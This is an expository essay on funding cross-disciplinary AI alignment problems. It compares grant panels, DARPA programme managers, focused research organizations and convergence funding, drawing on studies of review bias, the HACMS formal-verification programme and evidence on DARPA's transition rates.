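# Program managers, focused research organizations and convergence funding for alignment problems between disciplines

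## Why problems between disciplines are hard to fund

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It is based in machine learning, the part of computer science in which engineers train a system on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Some alignment problems are cross-cutting, meaning that they need several disciplines or teams, none of which treats the problem as its own. Besides machine learning, these problems may need methods from economics, law, philosophy, mathematical logic or security engineering.

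Funders usually organize grant competitions by discipline, so researchers whose problem falls between disciplines have no obvious competition to enter. There are three well-known ways around this. Some agencies hire an expert, called a program manager, to design a set of projects and pick the teams. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, developed this approach, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has adapted it. Other funders pay for a focused research organization (FRO), a temporary nonprofit with its own staff that builds one tool or dataset. Still others keep the grant competition but open it to teams from several disciplines working on a specific problem, an approach called convergence research. Whether alignment needs any of these depends on how poorly ordinary grants serve it.

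### Three problems without an owner

Failures among many interacting AI agents are one example of a problem between disciplines. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, for example by running code, buying things or sending messages, while a simple chatbot only answers. A developer can test one agent thoroughly and still learn little about what thousands of them will do when they trade, negotiate and pass instructions to each other. Two pricing agents might settle on a high price although nobody told either of them to collude, and a malicious instruction might spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Machine learning can explain how each agent learned its behavior. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, covers the incentives between agents. Security engineering covers the attacks, and economists and lawyers have long experience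 with rules that restrain self-interested parties.

Another problem between disciplines is deciding whose preferences a safety specification, a written statement of what a system must and must not do, should reflect. For a system that gives medical advice, patients, doctors, insurers and regulators may all want different specifications, and somebody has to decide whose wishes count and for how much. Political philosophers have arguments about how to decide this. Social choice theorists study rules for combining many people's rankings into one, survey researchers and psychologists know how to find out what people want, and lawyers know which bodies have the authority to decide. Machine learning researchers have to turn the answer into something a system can learn from. If the others are missing, the engineers will pick a default, because the system has to do something.

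The last example is proving that AI-written software is correct. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) point to Lean, software for writing and checking proofs, which has become central to AI systems that prove theorems. They argue that AI help with theorems about software could make software more secure. This work needs logicians and programming-language researchers, who know what a proof about a program looks like, and machine learning researchers, who can train systems to produce many such proofs. It also needs someone who knows what the program is for. A proof that an insulin pump's code meets its specification is of little use if the specification has the wrong dose, and neither the logician nor the machine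 learning researcher is likely to notice that error.

In all three cases, a specialist can publish respectable work on one part of the problem. A logician can get an ordinary grant to improve the proof checker, and a machine learning group can get one to improve the code generator, while nobody writes the specification for the pump.

### How a panel decides

The ordinary project grant starts from a discipline. For a study in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019), Michael Piore, Phech Colatat and Elisabeth Reynolds interviewed 22 faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 12 current or former program managers and agency officials. The interviewees seemed to share one picture of peer review. In this picture, an agency issues a call for proposals to a discipline, and researchers from that discipline apply. The agency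 recruits a panel from the same discipline to rank the proposals, then funds them in rank order until the money runs out. Afterwards it asks for reports but makes no effort to hold researchers to what they proposed. Piore and his co-authors add that the two big civilian funders of American academic science, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), work much like this, though with important qualifications.

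The NIH and NSF reject most proposals. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) puts the success rate at fewer than one in six for the NIH and one in four for the NSF. It also cites earlier research in which, after between a third and a half of rejections, the applicants dropped the line of work altogether. With success rates this low, a lukewarm review is enough for a proposal to fail, because the agency funds from the top of its ranked list and stops well before the middle.

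Suppose a proposal on the preferences question needs approval from two panels, one in computer science and one in philosophy. If each panel funds 20% of the proposals it sees and decides independently, the chance that both approve is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A third such panel, in law, would lower the chance to 0.8%.

The 4% figure assumes that the two panels decide independently. If both respond to the same underlying quality, approval by one makes approval by the other more likely. The chance of passing both is 10% if the second panel approves half of what the first approves, and 20% if the two always agree. The 4% therefore illustrates a mechanism and should not be read as an estimate. The mechanism is different when a single panel decides, because its members can judge one part of the proposal with confidence but must take the rest on trust. How much either mechanism hurts proposals in practice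 is an empirical question.

### Evidence on mixed and novel proposals

Researchers who work between fields have long complained that their work is hard to fund, but the evidence was thin because most analyses covered only funded proposals or a sample of applications. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) uses all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014, both funded and rejected. The programme is well suited to comparing proposals across disciplines because it covers basic research in every field, from the arts to physics, in one national competition.

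Applicants to the programme must label each proposal with one or more of 1,238 field codes and give each code a percentage. The codes form a tree, with fields nested in groups and groups in broad divisions. Bromham and colleagues took a measure that ecologists use to compare species diversity between places and applied it to this tree. The score runs from 0, for a proposal in a single field, to 1, for an even split between fields as far apart as the tree allows. A biologist's project with an artist therefore scores higher than a biochemist's project with a geneticist. The score does not depend on whether applicants call their work interdisciplinary, a word people use or avoid depending on what they think reviewers like.

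The higher the score, the lower the chance of a grant. In the fitted model, with *D* for the score,

probability of funding = 1 / (1 + exp(1.355 + 0.403 × *D*)).

That gives 20.5% for a single-field proposal, 17.4% for one halfway up the scale and 14.7% for one at the top. The odds at the top are about a third lower than at the bottom. This penalty is far smaller than the fall from 20% to 4% in the two-panel illustration. One plausible reason is that the Australian applicants entered a single competition and didn't have to persuade two funders.

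Field success rates, university strength and team size do not explain why mixed proposals are funded less often. If mixed proposals simply averaged the success rates of their component fields, those led from low-success fields would do better than unmixed ones and those led from high-success fields would do worse, but proposals led from nearly all fields did worse when mixed. Adding the applicants' institution to the model barely changed the slope, from −0.40 to −0.39. Proposals with more chief investigators did slightly better.

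The Australian result from Bromham and colleagues is a correlation, so it cannot show whether the reviewers or the proposals are at fault. Bammer's response, *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, blames the review process, because researchers from one discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a proposal plans to integrate several. Bromham and colleagues take that explanation seriously, but they also allow that interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused or less good on average, partly because mixed teams spend time and effort learning to work together.

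Boudreau and colleagues studied reviewers more directly, in an experiment at a US medical school that was about to award seed grants for research on endocrine disease. They changed the school's review procedure so that they could measure how evaluators scored proposals. The school received 150 short proposals, each from a single author. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from its faculty, some who published on the disease and some with no connection to it, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, for 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

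Contrary to the usual complaint, evaluators whose own publications were closest to a proposal's topic gave it the lowest scores. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the closest did (1.10 in one version of the analysis and 0.86 in the strictest), against a standard deviation of 2.6 for all scores. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more of a proposal's flaws. On this evidence, outsiders are more generous, so a proposal that mixes disciplines should benefit from evaluators who only partly know its subject.

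High novelty had the opposite effect. The team had a librarian tag every proposal with standard medical keywords, then measured what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Evaluators scored the most novel proposals 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. This is the more worrying finding for cross-cutting problems, since a proposal that joins two fields, such as the philosophy of democracy and machine learning, will tend to contain pairs of keywords that have not appeared together before.

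The novelty figure is weaker evidence than the distance figure. Researchers cannot assign novelty at random, so Boudreau and colleagues had to control for the author's publication record, the length of the text and many other factors, which they could do for only 689 of the pairs. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that very novel projects turn out worse on average. The evaluators were also all medical researchers at one institution. A cell biologist and a kidney specialist work in much closer fields than a logician and a political scientist, and outsiders may stop being generous as the distance grows.

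*Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict pessimism about funding for interdisciplinary research. The study used records of 44,419 grants made between 2006 and 2018 by the seven UK research councils, each of which covers its own group of disciplines. It paired researchers who had won money from at least two councils with researchers who had won it from only one, matching them on university, number and size of grants, publications and citations for 2006 to 2010. It then followed 709 such pairs from 2011 to 2018.

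The cross-council researchers won an average of 0.23 more grants each (standard error 0.10), or roughly one extra grant for every four researchers over eight years. Their average grant also ranked 3.35 percentile points higher in value among grants from the same council and year, although that estimate is only about twice its standard error. In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, however, the cross-council researchers' grants ranked 3.37 percentile points lower for citations to the resulting papers.

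The two findings can both be true because Bromham and colleagues counted proposals and Sun and colleagues counted people. A researcher can have a lower success rate per application and still end up with more grants by applying more often. Going by the two ends of the Australian trend line, someone would need about 14 maximally mixed proposals to win as many grants as 10 single-field proposals bring. Sun and colleagues could not check this explanation because they had no data on rejected applications. They acknowledge it but think it more likely that people who cross fields get better at raising money over time. Selection probably also plays a part, since everyone in their sample had already won grants and the cross-council group had already persuaded two councils, so the sample leaves out people who tried to cross over and failed. The experiment is consistent with both studies, because reviewers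 can penalize very novel proposals while people who learn to write proposals that worry reviewers less still have good careers.

The British result does not show that panels treat work between disciplines fairly, because Sun and colleagues counted a person as cross-council if two councils had ever funded them, even if the grants were unrelated. A computer scientist could win a grant from the engineering council for a theorem prover, and later one from the social science council for a survey of public attitudes, and prosper without anyone having funded work that joins the two. None of the three studies directly measured whether problems between disciplines go unaddressed in this way, and none concerned AI, so they apply to alignment only by analogy. The analogy seems fair for the moderate penalty that Bromham and colleagues found, but it does not support the claim that panels make cross-cutting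 work impossible.

Proposals are also lost before any panel meets. Bromham and colleagues note that a reputation for bias can discourage people from submitting mixed proposals, and the statistics omit proposals that were never submitted. Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, who founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to set up FROs, encountered a similar problem. Marblestone and colleagues report that scientists have experiments to run and papers to write, so they often have no good reason to sketch out large engineering-style projects without a credible offer of money. They also argue that universities do not supply the engineering teams that such projects need. They have an interest in making these arguments, but the point about incentives is hard to dispute, because few people will spend a month on a plan that no existing call would accept.

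### Three ways to fund around a problem

Better panels could recover some of this loss. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators and showing them a measure of each proposal's novelty. They warn that neither blinding nor averaging over more reviewers would remove a bias the reviewers share. The three alternatives go further by changing who picks the problem.

Convergence-research funding is closest to an ordinary grant. The funder names a specific problem, or asks applicants to name one, and requires applicants to combine methods from several disciplines to address it. The researchers remain employees of their universities, and the funding ends with the grant.

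In the DARPA model, a program manager chooses the problem, often after a year or more of reading, visits and workshops. Bonvillian and colleagues document that the manager takes outside experts' advice on the proposals but decides alone which to fund. Universities, companies and institutes still employ the researchers, and the money stops when the program ends, or sooner for a team whose work the manager drops.

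The founders of a focused research organization (FRO) pick one missing tool, dataset or method and persuade one or more backers to pay for it. The FRO employs its researchers directly, typically 10 to 30 people full-time on a total budget of $20–50 million. The funding ends after three to seven years, by which time the team should have found a lasting home for what it built.

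## How a DARPA program manager designs and runs a programme

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays outside teams, called performers, and groups their projects into programmes that each aim at one stated capability. Many descriptions of the program manager's job come from people who held it and liked it, and practice has varied with the director and the decade. Cheney and Van Atta (2019) traced how nine programmes began in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs* and found no single process. Several interviewees thought their own programme was atypical. Even so, most programmes go through roughly the same steps.

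### Hiring and the search for a problem

The first step is to find the manager. Windham (2019), in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, reports that the agency's director and its office directors, who each run one technical division, spend much of their time recruiting. They have to, because people leave so quickly. Ranka (2019), a manager from 2008 to 2013, writes in *DARPA* that the first contract lasts two years, managers usually stay for three to five, and about a fifth of them leave each year. Candidates arrive with an idea for a programme. Joshua Elliott, a manager from 2017 to 2023, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that a practice pitch was the biggest part of the interview. He reckons that nine times out of ten the new manager runs a modified version of the proposed programme or a different one entirely. The pitch therefore mainly tests the candidate's judgment.

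Good candidates may not take the job. Windham notes that professors can take leave but worry about abandoning their graduate students, while company employees usually have to resign, accept a lower salary and move to Washington. The lower salary would be a particular problem for an alignment programme, since many of the best-informed candidates work for AI companies. Cheney and Van Atta also found that DARPA recruited many managers from a small circle of universities and defense laboratories, often ones it already funded. Elliott says that DARPA gave little weight to skill at managing people when hiring, and that he took too long to acquire it himself.

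Once hired, the manager looks for a problem that is important and has recently become solvable. Larry Jackel knew machine learning but had never worked on robots (Jackel, 2019, *Program Management at DARPA*). He spent his first six months at the agency watching field tests in two robotics programmes he had inherited and asking questions. He worked out from the tests what was holding the robots back and proposed three programmes to fix it, largely with machine learning. Elliott, a physicist by training, got his idea for a programme on AI teammates from talking to psychologists about why some human teams do better than others.

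If an idea looks promising but unproven, the manager can pay for a small, quick study called a seedling. Ranka says its purpose is to move an idea "from disbelief to doubt." Cheney and Van Atta give an example from mathematics. Douglas Cochran, a DARPA manager, heard the Stanford mathematician Gunnar Carlsson explain how topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, might reveal patterns in huge data sets. Cochran paid for a seedling, which found patterns in one data set that existing methods had missed. That result persuaded DARPA's director to approve a full programme.

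The search can go wrong because applicants for money tell the manager what they think he wants to hear. Jackel's predecessor warned him that applicants would treat him like a king. Ranka worries that a manager who mocks the weak points of every proposal will stop hearing new proposals.

### The Heilmeier questions and approval

The search should leave the manager with answers to a set of questions known as the Heilmeier Catechism, after George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. In slightly shortened form, they are:

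1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and what limits them?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what difference will success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it is succeeding?

Ranka thinks a programme is not ready to start until all the questions have answers. He admits he knows no way to tell in advance whether a programme will succeed. The questions can only weed out plans that nobody has thought through.

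The Heilmeier questions also favor problems with a clear test. Suppose a manager wanted to fund work on whose preferences should shape an AI system that gives medical advice. The second question, how it is done today, is easy to answer, because engineers currently choose a default. The eighth, what the midterm and final exams are, is much harder. A performer can test whether the system follows a given specification, but it is unclear how to test whether the specification gives patients and insurers the right weight. The manager might settle for asking whether members of each group accept the result after a trial. The performers would then aim at acceptance, which may not be the same as fairness.

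The plan goes to the manager's office director and then to the agency's director, which Windham says are the only two levels of approval. Office directors often coach managers before the final pitch, as Jackel's did. Ranka says approval took anywhere from a few weeks to years.

A programme can do well even when the idea for it comes from DARPA's director rather than its program manager. Tony Tether, the director from 2001 to 2008, wanted a programme on computers that reason and learn from experience, so he hired the AI researcher Ron Brachman as an office director to build one. Brachman consulted other researchers and settled on a virtual assistant that could schedule meetings and find information. Cheney and Van Atta recount that Tether rejected the first proposal, which combined many branches of AI, and demanded one centered on learning. The program manager joined only after the performers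 had submitted their proposals. One of the programme's projects later gave rise to Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones.

Bad timing is harder for a director to catch. Elliott spent $10–12 million over four years on software that extracted cause-and-effect claims from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of the system with one, and it worked as well or better on the first attempt. The plan had been reasonable when he pitched it. Anyone designing a four-year AI programme today faces the same risk.

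### From an approved plan to funded teams

After approval, the manager has a budget and divides the problem into technical areas, each with its own call for proposals. Elliott's programme on AI teammates, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams, had three. One covered the AI agents and another the psychology and social science of teams. For the third, he wanted a single performer to build a virtual game world, design the experiments, connect everyone's software and evaluate the results.

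Ordinary grants rarely pay for a team like the one in that last TA, whose job is to join the other groups' work together. If no good team applies for one of the TAs, the method breaks down and the manager has to find another way to fill the gap. A manager who draws the boundaries between TAs badly may not discover the mistake until the parts fail to fit together.

The public call, known as a Broad Agency Announcement, sets out the goal, the measures of progress and the rules for applying. Ranka estimates a month to write it and get it cleared, 45 to 60 days for applicants to respond, two months to review the proposals and three months to sign contracts. He gives the total as about six months, although his figures add up to nearly eight. Managers often hold a workshop for applicants, where, for example, a logician with no contacts in industry can find an engineering firm to apply with.

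Ranka says that a good proposal takes several people about a month. Jackel could typically fund 10–20% of the proposals he received, a success rate no better than the NSF's and about the same as the NIH's. DARPA's advantage for researchers who work between disciplines is that the call names their problem and the person choosing proposals wants the disciplines combined.

A program manager has wide discretion in choosing proposals but needs approval for the final selection. Jackel appointed and led a handful of government employees who read and ranked about a hundred proposals. He then took the list to the director's office, which told him how far down the list it could fund. Elliott chose the proposals he wanted and asked his office's leadership to approve them. Jackel says that in later years managers asked for short papers first and discouraged weak applicants from writing full proposals.

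Such discretion makes favouritism easy. In the programme that led to Siri, it was clear early on which groups Brachman preferred. In the topology programme, the manager who followed Cochran had studied under the same adviser as Carlsson, and later became a vice president of the company Carlsson founded on the programme's results. Cheney and Van Atta see this as an example of a close network whose members fund and recruit one another, but do not allege wrongdoing. Even so, an outsider with a better idea might have struggled to get into the programme.

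### Tests, milestones and transition

Performers want their own results to look good, so the manager needs tests they do not control. Jackel helped plan the robot trials and spent much of his time in the mountains or the desert watching them. In Elliott's programme, a separate performer ran the evaluation. Ranka recommends measures that specify the desired capability but not the method, so that teams using different methods face the same test. Staff on the programme behind Siri compared how the system performed with learning to how it would have performed without it.

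The manager also sets milestones, which are results due by a set date. Between milestones, Elliott held working calls five times a week, spent whole days at performers' sites and gathered everyone, sometimes 200 people, every six months. He admits that he took on too many programmes at once and overlooked some things.

A milestone can be a poor guide if the manager set it before anyone understood the problem. Windham says that some directors did not hold projects to their original milestones, while others made managers get formal approval to change them. Requiring approval makes it harder to excuse a failure by changing the milestone, but also harder to drop a milestone that turns out to measure the wrong thing.

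When a project produces too little, DARPA can stop it and spend the money elsewhere, and the director can end a whole programme. The agency has no separate evaluation office, so managers and their office directors judge work they chose themselves. This saves time but also tempts them to be lenient. Ranka guesses that five to ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. He counts the others as failures only if their managers misunderstood the problem, set poor goals or ignored risks.

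Stopping a programme can also harm researchers outside it. DARPA has supported AI in waves of about five years, and Cheney and Van Atta report that the end of a wave can badly disrupt the research community. Even a successful programme may lose its champion, because the manager usually leaves after a few years and a successor decides whether to continue the work.

The last step, transition, passes the results to people who will use, buy or maintain them. The military is DARPA's most natural customer, but even it may not want what DARPA has built. In the 1970s Heilmeier refused to build a prototype stealth aircraft without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force doubted that it needed one, and agreed only after a senior Pentagon official promised not to take the money from its existing programmes, especially the F-16 fighter. A smaller transition failed inside DARPA. The team behind Siri made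 a version of its assistant for program managers, but it never passed the agency's software certification.

Elliott describes transition as knocking on a thousand doors, which takes different skills from inventing a programme. The manager of an alignment programme would have to start on transition early, because there is no obvious single buyer for the results. AI companies would have to adopt them, or regulators would have to require them.

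### The manager as a broker

These steps don't explain how a manager brings together researchers who do not already work together. Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development*, studied this in DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office, which funds research on computer chips. Between 2006 and 2008, she conducted 50 interviews with managers, academics, start-up founders and staff at large computing companies. She found interviewees by asking the people she interviewed for more names, and checked the list against DARPA's archives. She also compared the researchers' publications and patents and attended industry conferences.

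Her study covers 1992 to 2008, including the change Tether made in 2001. Before then, the office mostly funded university researchers and rarely held them to fixed targets. Tether moved money towards established companies and tied it to reviews, typically every six to nine months, that could end a project. University computer scientists protested that the old DARPA was dead. Fuchs found that managers did much the same things in both periods. They gathered leading researchers to discuss what might be possible, funded separate groups working on a common theme and made them present their work to each other. They also endorsed promising directions, which helped attract other funders, and tried not to become the only source of support.

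One manager's story about mixing silicon with germanium to make faster chips shows how this worked. Jason Woo, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed the manager a graph of how an important electrical property changed with the share of germanium. The graph had two data points, and the manager said he needed a third. Woo faxed him one the next day and received a small grant. The manager also knew of similar work by Eugene Fitzgerald, later a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then telephoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that Meyerson was studying the same effect, and gave him about $2 million.

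Fuchs found no joint papers or patents by the three. She suggests that the manager may have been the only person who knew what all of them were doing. In sociology, a broker is someone who links people who are otherwise unconnected. Fuchs thinks a DARPA manager is often a broker, but also deliberately changes who talks to whom and pays people to work in a common direction. Fitzgerald and Meyerson, for example, had to present their work to each other at DARPA workshops.

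The study is good evidence of what managers do but weaker evidence that their work changes the outcome. Fuchs chose silicon-germanium after it had reached mainstream production, and much of the account comes from a manager who had reason to remember his part as important. IBM was already investigating the effect when the manager called. Fitzgerald and Meyerson had both been publishing on silicon-germanium since 1986, so they could have read each other's papers even if they never wrote one together. They also worked in neighboring fields. Introducing a logician to a political scientist is harder, because they may not agree on what counts as a result.

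The workshops help people coordinate by sharing knowledge, but they can also leave a programme with several copies of one idea. A professor who had attended a workshop told Fuchs angrily that the companies all explained their plans to each other and all did the same thing.

### What several bets buy

DARPA often funds competing approaches because the manager can't tell which will work. One manager told Fuchs that he had persuaded the director to fund six performers. He argued that if he funded only four and they all failed, one of the two he left out might still have worked.

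A simple calculation supports him. If each of six approaches independently has a 20% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. With four approaches it would be 59%.

Staging makes it affordable to try six approaches at once. Suppose a first phase costs $1 million per team and finishing an approach costs another $9 million. Funding all six to the end would cost $60 million. If the manager instead funds six first phases and then finishes one approach only if any prove viable, the expected cost is $6 million plus 74% of $9 million, or about $12.6 million. The chance of ending up with a viable approach is still 74%.

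This arithmetic assumes that early tests reveal which approaches are viable, but real tests are sometimes wrong. If the first phase rejects 30% of viable approaches, the chance that at least one viable approach survives falls from 74% to 60%. The manager will also waste money on approaches that pass early and fail later.

Independence is an even bigger assumption. Six teams might have different methods for proving that AI-written software is safe, but all assume that somebody can write down exactly what the software should do. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each method has a 40% chance of being viable when it is, then each team still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one is viable is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁶), or 48%. Adding more teams that share the assumption hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 50%.

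A manager who notices the shared assumption can test it with a seedling before paying six teams. This won't raise the 48% chance of success, but it can avoid a wasted first phase. Alternatively, the manager can replace some of the teams. If two of the six used approaches that did not need the assumption, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the overall chance would rise to 64%.

Cross-cutting problems are also harder because their TAs are usually parts of one system, and all of them have to work. If a programme needs three TAs, and each independently has the 74% chance of success from the first calculation, the chance that all three succeed is about 40%. The manager therefore has to watch the weakest TA as well as back several approaches to each.

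### HACMS: proving that a helicopter is hard to hack

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to build vehicles that remote attackers could not take over. Kathleen Fisher, a programming-language researcher who later joined ARIA, started it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since reused HACMS's central idea. People involved in HACMS wrote the main account of it, *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), but the paper describes the tests in enough detail for readers to judge them.

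The idea was to use formal verification (machine-checked proofs) to rule out many of the bugs that hackers exploit. Researchers had promised this for decades without delivering it for software large enough to be useful. Two recent pieces of work persuaded DARPA that the time had come, and they gave it an answer to the Heilmeier question of why the approach might work. One was seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system that must run with full privileges) that its designers had proved correct. The other was CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning.

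HACMS needed several disciplines at once. Its aircraft team included operating-system researchers from the Australian group that had built seL4, and the software company Galois, which designed programming languages that prevent certain errors. The aerospace company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for checking the design of the whole system, and Boeing supplied a helicopter and the engineers who knew it. A red team of professional hackers attacked the results.

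The programme worked with vehicles in pairs. All the researchers could study an open-source quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, and try out their tools on it. Boeing did not want to share the software of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, so its own engineers then applied the tools to that aircraft. An alignment programme could do the same by developing methods on an AI model that anyone can download, then having a company's staff apply them to its private model.

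At the start, the red team had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration, the team took over the quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. Three 18-month phases followed, each ending with another round of attacks. Because a drone that ignored every message would be secure but useless, the red team also checked whether each vehicle still did its job.

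In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the software was free of a large class of memory errors and would reject any message without the right credentials. They also proved that a valid message would eventually reach the motor controller if it reached the aircraft. The new version had almost all the functions of the old one. After another six weeks with full access to the code, the red team could not break in by radio.

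That result is impressive, but it partly reflects the original quadcopter's lack of any security. An ordinary check on who was sending commands should have stopped at least the simplest hijackings without any proofs. Surviving six weeks of attacks also does not show that the system has no weaknesses.

The second phase was a harder test. Real vehicles contain old software that nobody will rewrite, so the researchers added an unverified camera application running on Linux, a common operating system. They used seL4 to isolate it from the code that handled communications with the ground, then gave the red team full control of the Linux side. The attackers wrecked the camera application, as expected, but could not reach anything else, even when they attacked the quadcopter in flight. This is stronger evidence for formal verification, because the attackers were already inside the computer and a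 formally verified barrier contained them. The Boeing helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

In the third phase the researchers added a verified check that keeps the aircraft within a set area whatever its other software does. At the final demonstration, neither malicious software loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera sold with malicious software already installed could make the helicopter leave that area. The approach is attractive for AI systems whose inner workings nobody can verify, because the check works without information about what the rest of the software is doing. But harmful advice is much harder to define exactly than an area where a helicopter should not fly.

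The proofs also covered only part of the danger. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle, and its proofs did not protect against radio jamming. A proof can fail if one of its assumptions is false, and Fisher and colleagues give the C compiler CompCert as an example. Researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including a few in CompCert. Those few were in a part that the proof did not cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. In six years of computing time, the tests found none of the errors in CompCert's verified core that they found in the other compilers.

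Formal verification was also slow and expensive. The seL4 team needed about two person-years to design and write roughly 10,000 lines of code, then 11 more to prove them correct and another nine to improve its proof tools. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world. They advise verifying the parts on which everything else depends and using those parts to contain the rest.

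HACMS researchers began moving their tools into military use before the programme ended. They worked with the teams responsible for ground robots, self-driving transport vehicles, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Each of these studies produced a report on which HACMS tools could help, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system. Fisher and her co-authors hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs of correctness in their contracts, and that suppliers would then use the same skills on civilian products such as pacemakers and insulin pumps.

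## What the evidence says about DARPA and its imitators

HACMS produced a helicopter that resisted its attackers, and another DARPA programme led to Siri, but a few successful programmes can't show that DARPA's method beats other ways of spending the money. Admirers usually cite a longer list of successes, with the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft at the top. People draw up such lists after the fact and leave out programmes that looked just as promising at the start but came to nothing. Because of this survivorship bias, nobody can tell from the lists how often the method succeeds.

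DARPA also has two advantages that have nothing to do with its program managers and that an alignment programme would lack. The first is its budget for outside research, which *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts at about $3 billion a year. An agency that spent on that scale for decades would have some famous successes even if it chose projects badly. The second is that DARPA belongs to the same department as its main customer, the military.

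Agencies of this kind are hard to judge because their successes are rare. Suppose one programme in 100 transforms its field. An agency that has finished 50 programmes then has a 61% chance of having had no such success. An agency twice as good, with a rate of one in 50, would still have a 36% chance of having had none. Having no breakthrough after 50 programmes, or having one early, is therefore only weak evidence of how good an agency is. Azoulay and colleagues make the same point about legislators, who must set budgets long before the rare successes could appear.

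Secrecy also makes DARPA harder to study. Azoulay and colleagues know of only two academics who have worked in its internal archives, so most research on the agency relies on interviews. A few studies provide stronger evidence because they follow failures as well as successes or have a comparison group.

### A count that includes failures

DARPA paid the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies to find out how many DARPA products had reached the armed forces. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) lists at least 124 unclassified products over forty years, about 50 of them from the 1990s. That total works out to about three a year, but the study gives the average as 1.6. More seriously, nobody knew how many programmes DARPA had started over those years, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from the count.

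To get a rate, Richardson's team followed every new programme it could find from fiscal year 1991. DARPA technology usually takes five to twenty years to get into a fielded system, so the team wanted a year long enough ago for results but recent enough for records. It compared budget data, directors' statements and public calls for proposals, and found 18 programmes, plus one on drug enforcement that it left out as untypical. It then interviewed the managers, and often contractors and military staff, to find out what had happened to each programme.

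Twelve of the 18 programmes, or 67%, had led to a transition. The team had expected about 25%, based partly on how often companies' development projects succeed in the market. Looking for an explanation, the team noticed that five of the programmes existed specifically to get technology into military systems faster, and that four were consortia in which companies shared the costs. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five (56%) of the other nine, which were closer to DARPA's usual work.

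Five out of nine is very little evidence. Even if the nine were a random sample of DARPA's ordinary programmes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 86%. They all came from 1991, so the sample was not random. The team rated the products of that year's programmes as having less impact than those of the 1990s as a whole (1.3 against 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3), and suspected that the 1991 programmes had taken fewer risks than usual.

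The team's definition of success matters as much as the size of its sample. The team counted a transition when a product entered a fielded military system, or a major one still in development, as long as DARPA had played a substantial part. A programme could miss its original goal and still count. Ranka, the former manager, used a much stricter test when he guessed that five to ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. His guess is therefore compatible with the 67%, and a funder who quotes either figure should say which definition of success it uses.

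Some of the study's errors understate DARPA's success. Only half of the 12 successes were on the team's earlier list of 1990s transitions, so the total of 124 probably misses many others. Companies often fail to mention DARPA's early support, and managers leave before anyone writes down what their programmes achieved. One of the six programmes without a transition was still under development. Other errors probably overstate DARPA's success, because DARPA commissioned the study, many interviewees had run the programmes being studied, and the team assigned the impact ratings itself.

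The six programmes that did not transition are more instructive than the transition rate. In three of them, the team found no clear objective or transition plan, and the armed services had shown little interest. Asking the Heilmeier questions should reveal these faults before a programme starts.

### Do managers favor the people they know?

*DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025) examines whether DARPA managers use their discretion to favor organizations they know, and whether that wastes money. It combines records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019, obtained through freedom-of-information requests, with the managers' biographies and patent data on the recipients. Each of its 8,139 observations covers one recipient on one project under one manager in one year. A recipient counts as "connected" if the manager had previously worked or studied there.

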